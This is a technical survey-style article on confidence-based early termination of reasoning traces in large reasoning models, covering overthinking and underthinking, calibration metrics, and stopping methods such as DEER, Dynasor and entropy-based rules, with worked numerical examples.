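# Confidence-Based Termination of Reasoning Traces in Large Reasoning Models

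## What a confidence-based stopping rule does

A large reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The steps often improve the answer, but they take time and computing power, and the model frequently keeps writing after it has found the answer. Under a confidence-based stopping rule, software running alongside the model measures at intervals how confident the model is in the answer it would give at that moment, and ends the reasoning once the measured confidence passes a set level. Most evidence on such rules comes from mathematics and science questions given to open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 32 billion parameters.

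### The reasoning trace and its end

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a large reasoning model's output as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and the models derived from it, the reasoning trace is the text between a start-of-thinking marker and an end-of-thinking marker. These markers are tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes one at a time. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b instead writes its reasoning and its answer into separate channels, with markers that close one and open the other.

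By default, the model stops reasoning when it generates the end-of-thinking marker (*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). Nothing outside the model checks whether an answer is ready. The timing depends on the model's training and on how the software picks each token, and both can delay the stop.

Training can encourage overlong reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, as a score for a right answer plus a score for correct format, with equal weight. Neither score penalizes length, so 500 superfluous tokens after a right answer don't lower the reward, and the average response grew longer as training went on. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, also gives every token in a response the same credit, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) notes, so tokens that repeat an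 answer get as much credit as tokens that led to it. In its original form, GRPO also averages over the length of the response, which dilutes the penalty on long wrong traces, according to *Know When to Stop* (2026). A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 over 10,000. Later variants of the algorithm correct this bias.

Standard sampling, which draws each token from the next-token probabilities alone, adds to the problem. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, show a model that derives the right answer within 500 tokens and then writes 452 more. They compared standard sampling with a search that keeps the four partial traces with the highest average log-probability. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with 3,419 tokens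 per response under standard sampling, and 92% right with 2,609 tokens under the search. The end-of-thinking marker could have a low next-token probability even where it closed a trace with a high average log-probability, so standard sampling tended not to select it.

The search experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that the model assigns high probability to short, good traces. This is narrower than their conclusion that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, because the search changes the whole trace and not only its end. A stopping rule depends on whether a reading taken partway through an ordinary trace shows that the trace could end there, which the experiment does not establish.

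### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the answer is available. The term became common with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), which shows QwQ-32B-Preview giving 13 successive solutions to one problem and found more of these repeated solutions on easier problems than on harder ones. Overthinking usually wastes tokens. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. Overthinking can also lose a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models often reach the correct answer, keep generating, and then abandon it.

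Underthinking is the opposite fault, in which the model abandons or ends a line of reasoning before reaching an answer it could have reached. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a response in which QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 lines of thought on one problem. In the first, which took 411 tokens, the model recognised that the equations described two ellipses. Wang and colleagues judged that pursuing this line would have led to the right answer, but the response ran to 7,681 tokens and ended in a wrong guess. A model can therefore underthink even in a very long trace, so the two faults cannot be distinguished by length alone.

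A stopping rule can cause underthinking by cutting off a model that would have kept reasoning. To identify these cases, we compare the stopped trace with the full run, in which the same model reasons until it stops by itself. An early stop is a premature exit if it gives a wrong answer when the full run would have ended at the right one. If the full run would also have ended wrong, the early stop saves tokens without reducing accuracy.

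When a rule stops reasoning once confidence exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold saves tokens and reduces overthinking but causes more premature exits on questions that need long work. Stopping early reduces accuracy much more on some questions than on others. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, made the model Qwen3-14B skip its reasoning altogether. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 70.0% to 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), seventeen models that answered without thinking scored 81% to 97% on the easy questions and 3.5% to 32% on the hard ones, though part of that gap would remain for models that do reason.

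### The four parts of a stopping method

Nearly all the methods share one structure, which *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) formalizes in an audit of ten of them. Let $x$ be the question and $r_t$ the trace up to token $t$.

The checkpoint function $S(x, r_t)$ equals 1 at positions where the software applies the stopping rule and 0 elsewhere. Checkpoints might fall at paragraph breaks, fixed intervals, or words that often signal a change of direction, such as "Wait".

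At a checkpoint, a verifier computes a confidence signal, $u_t = \pi(x, r_t)$, which can be a number or some other reading. Some verifiers compute it from the model's internal activations. Others have the model produce a trial answer and examine that, which uses extra tokens that should be counted when calculating the savings.

The stopping rule $G(u_t, r_t)$ maps the confidence reading to 1 (stop) or 0 (continue). The simplest rule applies a single threshold. Other rules stop only after several trial answers in a row agree.

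Last comes the intervention $\tau$, the text that makes the model answer, usually the end-of-thinking marker. The model $M$ then writes its final answer from the shortened trace:

$$y \sim M(\cdot \mid x,\ r_t \circ \tau)$$

where $\circ$ means "followed by".

Nguyen and colleagues print a gpt-oss-20b trace for the problem of finding the number from 0 to 999 which, multiplied by 997, leaves remainder 1 on division by 1,000. The model uses the fact that 997 is 3 less than 1,000 to reduce the problem to finding $x$ such that $3x$ leaves remainder 999, and gets 333. It then confirms the answer by multiplying 997 by 333 to get 332,001. After stating the answer, it generates text doubting it, derives 333 again by a different method, and states it again.

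DEER, the method of Yang and colleagues, places its checkpoints at words such as "Wait", which occurs twice in this trace. At the first "Wait", the model has written $3x = 999$ but has not yet divided. The software replaces "Wait" with a prompt for a final answer, and the model gives a trial answer. The software then computes a confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. If the confidence is 0.80, it is below the 0.95 threshold that Yang and colleagues set, so the software discards the trial answer and the trace resumes where it left off. The second "Wait" falls in the middle of the checking multiplication, and the trial answer is now 333. If its confidence is 0.99, the software ends the trace by inserting the end-of-thinking marker. The model then gives 333 as its answer without writing the rest of the check, the second derivation or the repeated announcements.

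If the division had gone wrong but confidence in the trial answer had still been high at that checkpoint, the rule would have stopped the trace prematurely, before the check that could have caught the mistake.

The intervention can also fail, because a model forced to answer may keep reasoning in its answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched forced answers for thinking markers and words such as "wait" and "hmm", and found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the early exits by Qwen3.5-4B and in almost none by gpt-oss-20b. Such searches miscount some cases, but those errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference between the models. When reasoning continues in the answer, counting only the tokens inside the trace overstates how many tokens were saved.

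### From a fixed budget to a confidence threshold

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the fixed-length forerunner of these methods. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the software sets a maximum and minimum number of reasoning tokens. At the maximum, it inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:". If the model tries to stop before the minimum, the software suppresses the marker and appends "Wait", which pushes the model to check its work or try another approach. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) combines the two operations to make every trace exactly the same length. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul report that using budget forcing to extend reasoning helps in some cases but not in others.

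In the four-part scheme, a maximum budget has one checkpoint and no confidence signal, so it stops a trace whose answer was settled long ago at the same point as one that is close to an answer. Yang and colleagues tested cuts at fixed fractions of the trace. With only the first 20% of its reasoning steps, the model still correctly answered 60.8% of the MATH-500 questions it had originally answered correctly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 35.1%, so the same cut-off does not suit both sets.

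Choosing a separate budget for each question helps, but traces on the same question can also differ. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from six open-weight models. On average, two traces from the same model on the same question differed by about 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after peak accuracy. The researchers then calculated the best results possible if the model's accuracy at every measured stopping point were known in advance. Matching the accuracy of full runs took 35.0% of the full reasoning budget with the best budget for each question, and 14.2% with the best stopping point for each trace. The highest achievable accuracy was about 76% with per-question budgets and 81% with per-trace stopping points, compared with 72% for full runs.

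These figures are upper bounds, and the second is probably a little too high. Guan and colleagues estimated accuracy at each point from 16 sampled answers, so picking the highest of many noisy estimates on a single trace inflates the result somewhat by chance, whereas sharing a budget across 16 traces averages out much of that noise. A working rule has no access to the accuracy curve and must use a confidence signal instead. How much of the gap it can close depends on how well that signal tracks accuracy.

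### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its values match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A signal can have either of these strengths without the other.

Suppose six of ten trial answers are right and four are wrong. Signal A gives all ten a confidence of 0.60, which is perfectly calibrated because 60% of them are right. But it is useless for stopping, because any threshold either accepts all ten or rejects all ten. Signal B gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.96. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

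Three standard measures put numbers on this. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the actual share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

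$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $N_1$ right answers and $N_0$ wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

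For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better and 0 is perfect. For AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.378 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.369 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Signal A scores better than Signal B on both ECE and the Brier score, even though it cannot support a stopping rule. The Brier score rewards discrimination, but here Signal B loses more for overconfidence than it gains for discrimination. Signal B is also easier to repair, since rescaling cannot give Signal A the ranking it lacks. With some labelled examples, a developer can move Signal B's threshold to 0.97 or rescale its values to match real frequencies, and neither step changes its ranking.

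Calibration matters when someone treats the threshold as the probability that an answer is correct. If a developer wants 95% of early answers to be right and therefore sets Signal B's threshold at 0.95, the rule accepts all ten answers, and four of them are wrong.

AUROC also needs some care, because researchers often compute it over answers to many questions. A signal that is high on easy questions and low on hard ones can score well even if it never changes within a trace. Such a signal would help predict which questions the model will get right, but not when to stop on any of them. To show when to stop, the signal has to rise within a single trace as the answer becomes available.

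## Measuring how much reasoning is wasted or cut short

### The earliest step that gives the final answer

Researchers usually measure overthinking after a run is complete. They split the recorded trace into steps at its line or paragraph breaks, then make the model give a trial answer after each step, using a copy of the trace up to that point. They find the earliest step whose trial answer matches the final answer and count all later tokens as overthinking.

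Let $a_k$ be the trial answer after step $k$, $a$ the final answer of the full run, and $n_k$ the number of tokens in step $k$ of a trace with $K$ steps. The earliest matching step $k^*$ and the wasted share $W$ are

$$k^*=\min\{k: a_k=a\},\qquad W=\frac{\sum_{k>k^*} n_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k}$$

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, ran this analysis on five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used four mathematics and olympiad sets and the GPQA science questions. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the earliest matching step. On half of the questions, most of the models had reached their final answer by 40% to 60% of the way through the trace. The final answer need not be right, so a trace that settles early on a wrong answer also counts as wasteful.

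A live stopping rule could not save this much, because it has no access to the final answer. In the gpt-oss-20b trace described earlier, the multiplication that confirms 333 counts as waste, but a live rule could skip it only by stopping before the result of the check was available.

Trial answers can also match the final answer by luck. If a question has four options and the model guesses at random after each of the first five steps, the chance that at least one guess matches is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. An answer can also appear, disappear and return. Suppose a trace has ten equal steps and the trial answers are 12, 40, 36 and then 40 to the end. The earliest match is at step 2, so the wasted share is 80%. Counting from step 4, when the answer settles at 40, reduces it to 60%. Counting from the point where the answer stops changing is therefore stricter, though that point can be identified only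 after the trace ends.

Finally, a stopping rule that uses trial answers during a live run has to generate extra tokens for them. PUMA, the stopping method that Min and colleagues built, reduced total tokens, including those used for trial answers, by 26.2% on average across the same models and test sets, with accuracy about the same as in full runs. That reduction is well below the 41% to 52% that the hindsight analysis suggests.

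The analysis cannot detect underthinking. If a model drops a promising line of thought before reaching an answer, every trial answer may be wrong, and the trace looks the same as one in which the model never had a good idea. Measuring underthinking requires examining the lines of thought themselves.

### The first studies of the two faults

In December 2024, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* divided responses from two open-weight models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, into solutions, or stretches that each arrive at an answer, and counted them. QwQ-32B-Preview gave two to four solutions in 76% to 80% of its responses, depending on the test set, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% to 63%. The study found that the later solutions did little to improve accuracy and differed little from the earlier ones.

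Models produce more solutions on easier problems, but those solutions are shorter, so four solutions to an easy problem may take fewer tokens than one solution to a hard problem.

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues studied underthinking in the same two models on three sets of challenging problems. They divided responses into thoughts, using words such as "alternatively" that signal a change of approach. The models switched thoughts more often on harder problems. Wrong responses contained 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and 5.18 times as many switches, so the models switched about 1.6 times as often per token and spent less time on each thought.

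Their measure of underthinking looks only at wrong responses. It asks how much of each response came after the first thought that could have led to the right answer. If the response has $T$ tokens and that thought ends at token $\hat T$, the score is

$$1-\frac{\hat T}{T}$$

and the score is 0 if the response contains no such thought. In the ellipse problem from the previous section, the promising thought took 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 0.95. A high score means that the model had a workable idea early and spent most of its tokens elsewhere. The measure depends on a judgement about where the abandoned thought would have led, because the model never followed it to an answer.

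Wang and colleagues also tested a penalty on switching thoughts. It lowers the probability of words that open a new thought during generation, so the model tends to stay longer with the current one. The penalty raised accuracy on challenging test sets without retraining. This is better evidence that switching does harm than the comparison of right and wrong responses, because the penalty changes the amount of switching on the same questions. In that comparison, wrong responses might contain more switches simply because they come from harder questions.

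### How early the answer becomes available

In the pilot study by Yang and colleagues, stopping after 20% of the reasoning steps preserved 60.8% of right answers on MATH-500 but only 35.1% on GPQA. The real difference is probably larger, because guessing raises the GPQA figure more. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would keep 25% of its right answers. Guessing helps much less on MATH-500, where most answers are numbers or expressions. If a model had already worked out some GPQA answers at the 20% point and guessed the rest at random, a survival rate of 35.1% would mean that it had worked out only about 13%. This estimate is rough because models don't guess evenly among the options.

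Yang and colleagues also found that about 75% of questions had at least one early stopping point that gave the right answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half of the trace. For a few questions, the model was right only if it stopped early. The best point to stop for correcting wrong answers was 40% of the way through the steps on the mathematics questions and 50% on GPQA. These figures again come from checking the stopping points against the known answers, so they show that good stopping points exist but not that a rule could find them.

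### Why wrong traces are longer

Wrong traces tend to be much longer than right ones. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) reports that right traces averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000, in an analysis centred on the small model Qwen3-4B and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, which alone could create this gap, so the gap does not establish that longer reasoning causes errors.

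Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. Within each question, right and wrong traces have exactly the same length:

| | Right traces | Wrong traces | Tokens in every trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 9 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Harder question | 2 | 8 | 28,000 |
| Average tokens over both questions | 11,600 | 25,800 | |

The averages are close to those Hosseini and colleagues found, even though length has no effect on accuracy in this example. Most of the right traces come from the easier question and most of the wrong ones from the harder question.

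The limit on trace length may add to the gap. Hosseini and colleagues capped traces at 32,000 tokens and made the model answer when it reached the cap. Some of the longest traces may therefore have led to wrong answers because the cap cut them short, which would be a case of too little reasoning. The cap also lowers the average length of wrong traces, since some would have continued well past it.

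Length can still help determine when to abandon a trace. When Hosseini and colleagues added a hard limit of 40 steps to DEER, it used fewer tokens on wrong traces. Length only has to predict failure to be useful in this way, but finding out whether a shorter trace would have given a better answer requires comparing traces of different lengths on the same question.

### Changing the length on the same question

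Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison by cutting recorded traces at random positions. Random cuts avoid the misleading pattern that could arise if a stopping method determined where the traces ended. They sampled 30 questions from the 2026 AIME and between 128 and 196 from each of four other sets, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and programming. The model gave eight independent answers at each position, and the share of correct answers estimates its chance of being right if the reasoning stopped there. A single trace could require up to 512 answers.

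If more reasoning never hurt, this chance would stay level or rise along the trace. The estimates would still fall sometimes by accident. A model with a 90% chance of being right at two positions could easily give eight right answers at one and six at the other. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the average fall from earlier to later positions and subtracted the amount that chance would explain. For question $i$ with $K_i$ positions and estimated accuracies $\hat p_{i1},\dots,\hat p_{iK_i}$, the average fall is

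$$A_i=\frac{2}{K_i(K_i-1)}\sum_{a<b}\max(\hat p_{ia}-\hat p_{ib},\,0)$$

If the model gets four, eight and six of its eight answers right at three successive positions, accuracy falls only from the second position to the third, by 0.25, and the average fall over all three pairs of positions is 0.083. To estimate how much of the average fall is due to chance, the researchers fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls, simulated answers from it, and computed the same average for the simulated answers.

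The falls exceeded the chance level by 1.17 percentage points on average. The largest excess was 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Further reasoning therefore sometimes reduces the chance of a right answer, but the average effect was small, and overall accuracy still rose with more reasoning. The average includes every pair of positions, most of which may show no fall, so it can hide large losses on a few traces. Some falls may also be temporary. If a random cut lands just after the model has generated an objection to a right answer, accuracy may dip there and recover once further reasoning resolves the objection.

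*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) lengthened traces instead of cutting them short, by repeatedly prompting the model to "Wait & think" when it would otherwise have answered. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with further thinking. The researchers argue that even the early rise was often misleading, because extra thinking made the model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning.

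Variety alone could have this effect. Suppose a model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong value. Spreading them out a little makes some of them land on the right value, so accuracy rises. Spreading them out further scatters them over many values, and accuracy falls again. If this explanation is right, a developer would do better to divide the tokens among several traces and take the most common answer. This approach gave consistent gains in the researchers' tests.

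The experiment used only mid-sized models and extended their reasoning past the point where they would have stopped by themselves. It is therefore good evidence against pushing a model to keep going. It is weaker evidence about the second half of an ordinary trace, which the model wrote without being pushed to continue. The random cuts are more informative about that half.

### Right answers that later reasoning undoes

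*Thinking Past the Answer* distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which the model keeps its right answer but wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which it reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. The researchers took a trial answer after every line of the trace and compared it with the true answer. Qwen3 reached a right answer and then lost it on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of 2025 AIME questions. Intern-S1, an open-weight model for scientific work, did so on 20.3% and 33.3%.

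The researchers also calculated the accuracy of a hypothetical rule that always stops at the first correct trial answer. On GPQA, the rule would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9%. This gain of 22.1 points equals the rate of harmful overthinking, since the rule succeeds on every question where any trial answer was correct. Nobody can use the rule in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

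These rates probably overstate how often a model loses an answer it had worked out rather than guessed. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 lines, so the model had about 125 chances to land on the right one of four options. The audit by Nguyen and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its hindsight reference counts a question as right if the model answers correctly at any of several reasoning budgets, and one of its test sets has only two answers per question. A model that guessed at random at four budgets would appear to get 94% of those questions right.

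Some evidence suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. In tests on models that read both images and text, *Thinking Past the Answer* found harmful overthinking in 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses should be more common with a fixed list of options, so if luck were the only cause, the multiple-choice rate should be the higher one. The comparison is less decisive because the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

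In the same tests, the chance that a trace was still right fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after its first right answer. Only long traces continue for that many steps, and they come disproportionately from questions the model finds hard, so the drop does not mean that 100 more steps would ruin most right answers.

To find out why models lost correct answers, the researchers had another language model compare, in 4,842 cases, the last partial trace that gave the right answer with the full trace that gave the wrong one. Misread images and faulty logic caused most of the losses. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any combination of model and test set. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation.

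Nguyen and colleagues measured how often models lost a right answer after reasoning further, using a method less affected by lucky guesses. They took points where one stopping method had ended a trace with a right answer, then counted how many answers were wrong where other methods stopped later on the same trace. On the 2026 AIME, the error rate ranged from 0.83% for gpt-oss-20b to 9.63% for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google. On MATH-500, it ranged from 1.57% to 5.22%. Rates were often higher outside mathematics, reaching 19.46% on GPQA and 20.59% on HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise false statements. However, Gemma 4 E4B had its lowest rate on HaluEval.

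These rates are not directly comparable with the 33.3% that *Thinking Past the Answer* reports for AIME questions, because the models and competition years differ, and one study counts final answers while the other counts later stopping points. Still, a stopping method usually requires some sign that the answer has settled, and correct answers that pass such a test seem to stay correct through further reasoning much more often. On mathematics, most of the benefit of stopping a model as it reasons should therefore come from saving tokens, with only a modest gain from keeping correct answers that the model would otherwise have abandoned.

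Later reasoning can also correct wrong answers. Min and colleagues found that when a simple confidence rule would have stopped at a wrong answer, the full run reached the right one in 42% of cases. Whether the tokens after an early trial answer are wasted therefore depends on the trace.

### What hidden traces prevent outsiders from measuring

All of these analyses require the raw trace, because researchers have to cut it at a chosen step and make the model answer from the part that remains. Developers of leading closed models generally withhold the raw trace, so outsiders cannot find the earliest matching step, test random exits or see whether the model dropped a promising thought. They can still compare accuracy and total token counts under the settings the developer offers.

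*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared GPT-5's accuracy at its minimal thinking setting with its accuracy when thinking was enabled. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% as average reasoning length rose from 0 to 477 tokens. On FRAMES, whose questions require several facts, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with an average of 675 reasoning tokens. Thinking helped, but these figures cannot show whether the model had reached its answer after 50 tokens or only at the end.

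More thinking also had mixed effects on false answers. With thinking enabled, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its rate of hallucination (made-up answers) also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden this increase, because a model can get more questions right while also giving false answers to questions it previously declined.

*OptimalThinkingBench* measures both wasted and insufficient reasoning with a single score that can be computed for closed models. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on easy questions, with a deduction for thinking tokens, and accuracy on hard questions, so it stays low unless both values are high. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking scored 97.4% on the easy questions and 32.1% on the hard ones, for a combined score of 48.3. GPT-4o scored 95.3% and 9.8%, for a combined score of 17.8. The score can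 be used to identify a model that spends too many tokens on easy questions or too little effort on hard ones, but not to find the point in a trace where the model should have stopped.

Outsiders can also run the same question at several effort settings, but each run produces a new trace. Traces from one model on one question can vary widely in how much of their reasoning is useful, so a difference between two settings mixes the effect of length with chance variation. Many runs per setting would average out the chance variation, but would still identify only the best setting for the question as a whole. The developer has the traces and can run the full analysis.

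## Reading confidence from an unfinished trace

A stopping rule that runs during generation can use only the question and the trace so far. Developers look for a confidence signal in the probabilities the model gives to a trial answer, the agreement between successive trial answers, the model's internal activations, and the model's own assessment of its reasoning. Some of these signals estimate whether the current answer is right, while others estimate only whether further reasoning would change it. Signals of the second kind can be high for a wrong answer if the model would keep it.

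The signals also need different kinds of access. Anyone who can read the trace and make the model continue from an edited copy can compare trial answers. Token probabilities require an interface that reports them, and activations are available only to someone who runs the model directly.

### The probability of a trial answer

DEER, which prompts for a trial answer at each "Wait", takes its signal from token probabilities. The prompt already contains the opening of an answer box, so the next tokens the model generates are the trial answer itself and not a lead-in to it. At each position in that answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software records the highest one. For a trial answer of $n$ tokens, Yang and colleagues combine these values as a geometric mean:

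$$C=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}\,p_i(v)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $i$. The software stops the trace if $C$ exceeds 0.95.

Suppose a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90. Their product, which is the probability the model gave the whole answer, is only 0.864. The rule stops the trace anyway because it uses the cube root of that product, which is 0.953.

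Taking the $n$th root keeps long answers from failing the test merely because they have more tokens to multiply. But the same score then indicates less certainty for a longer answer. A ten-token answer that scores 0.95 has a total probability of $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60. That figure can understate the model's confidence, because the remaining probability may include other ways of writing the same answer.

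A geometric mean can also hide a single weak token. If nine tokens have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.60, the score is 0.9502, which passes. This could easily happen with a fraction or an equation, where the model predicts most of the formatting with near certainty but gives one digit a lower probability. Using the lowest token probability instead of the mean would catch this case.

The confidence signal carries information about correctness. Yang and colleagues ran DEER on MATH-500 with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DEER stopped 87.6% of traces early, and 93.4% of those gave the right answer. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, so the traces it did not stop were right only about 63% of the time. Some of that difference must come from question difficulty, since a model is more confident on easy questions. The figures therefore show that DEER's confidence can separate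 likely successes from likely failures, but not that it rises at the right moment within a trace.

The choice of checkpoint matters too. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" in place of "Wait", the model reached about a third as many checkpoints. DEER then stopped 54.8% of traces, and 91.2% of those were right. By the same arithmetic, about 90% of the remaining traces were also right, so the traces stopped early were no longer much more accurate than the rest. A likely reason is that many easy traces ended on their own before the word appeared.

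*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence that trial-answer probability can be too high. On the Qwen3 models, DEER's original setup stops only if the model also generates the end-of-thinking marker by itself after the trial answer. Xiang and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, and confidence alone gave lower accuracy than either the marker alone or the full method. Some of DEER's reliability on these models therefore comes from the model's learned tendency to end its reasoning after an answer, rather than from the probability.

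Generating trial answers also takes time. Yang and colleagues report that DEER cut the average time per question by 27.9% to 40.1% on two mathematics sets, and that a version that generates the trial answer in parallel with the continuing trace cut it by 36.3% to 58.6%. But when Xiang and colleagues tested DEER on MATH-500, it raised the time per question from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, even though it shortened the output from 4,480 to 2,601 tokens. They attribute much of the slowdown to DEER's software, which waited for every question in a batch to finish generating before it evaluated any of them. Whether fewer tokens mean a faster answer depends on how the developer schedules the checks.

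Generating a trial answer takes the most compute in programming, where the answer may be a whole program. The score is also harder to interpret for programs. A 100-token program that scores 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.6% but may well be correct, because many different programs solve the same problem.

### Entropy and token confidence

A rule can avoid generating a whole trial answer. EAT, a method from September 2025, adds the end-of-thinking marker to a copy of the trace and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

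$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.60. If one other token has the remaining 0.40, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If 40 other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 3.10 bits. DEER's score would be the same in both cases because the highest probability is the same.

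The reading requires token probabilities but almost no extra computation, because the model only has to process the marker. But the first token after the marker may have little to do with the answer. If a model opens nearly every answer with the same word, the entropy there will be low whether or not it has solved the problem. Adding the opening of an answer box, as DEER does, reduces this effect, although the first token still covers only the start of a long answer.

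*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method by Yong and colleagues that averages an entropy score over every token of a trial answer. In the paper's formula, each token contributes only $-p\log p$ for its own probability $p$, not the sum over the whole vocabulary. This quantity is small when $p$ is close to either 1 or 0. A token with a probability of 0.90 contributes 0.137 bits and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.066, so the less likely token looks more certain. Models seldom generate tokens that unlikely, but using the full sum avoids the problem altogether.

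It would be cheaper still to read confidence from the ordinary trace, with no marker and no trial answer. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, looked for such a signal. At each token, they took the 20 most likely candidates and averaged their negative log-probabilities:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k\in \text{top }20}\log p_i(k)$$

The value is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms. The researchers aligned 3,200 traces from mathematics, science and programming at the point where each model first reached its final answer, then averaged confidence across them. Confidence rose sharply at that point, and the pattern was similar in each subject.

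In a single trace, however, the spike did not stand out from the noise. The averaging requires knowing where the answer appears, which is what a stopping rule has to find out. Models may also produce similar spikes when they write an intermediate answer that they later drop, and an average centred on the final answer cannot rule that out. Nagle and colleagues also found that "hmm" and "okay" were more common before the answer appeared and "another" was more common afterwards, but calculating those rates also requires knowing where the answer is. They therefore trained a classifier to combine whatever evidence the activations contain.

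### Agreement between successive trial answers

Dynasor checks whether the model's answer has settled, without using probabilities. At regular intervals, such as every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, it inserts a sentence worded as if the model had suddenly found the answer, followed by an empty answer box for the model to fill. It then records the trial answer, removes the inserted text and lets the trace continue. The version that Yang and colleagues tested ends the reasoning when three trial answers in a row match. Answer Convergence (Liu and Wang, 2025) also stops once the answer has settled.

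The method works with text alone, provided that the software can insert words into the trace. A ten-token trial answer every 64 tokens adds about 16% to the tokens generated, and doubling the interval halves that overhead. The rule also delays stopping, because the model must keep reasoning while the software collects matching answers. If the rule requires three matching answers at 128-token intervals, the delay is at least 256 tokens from the first one.

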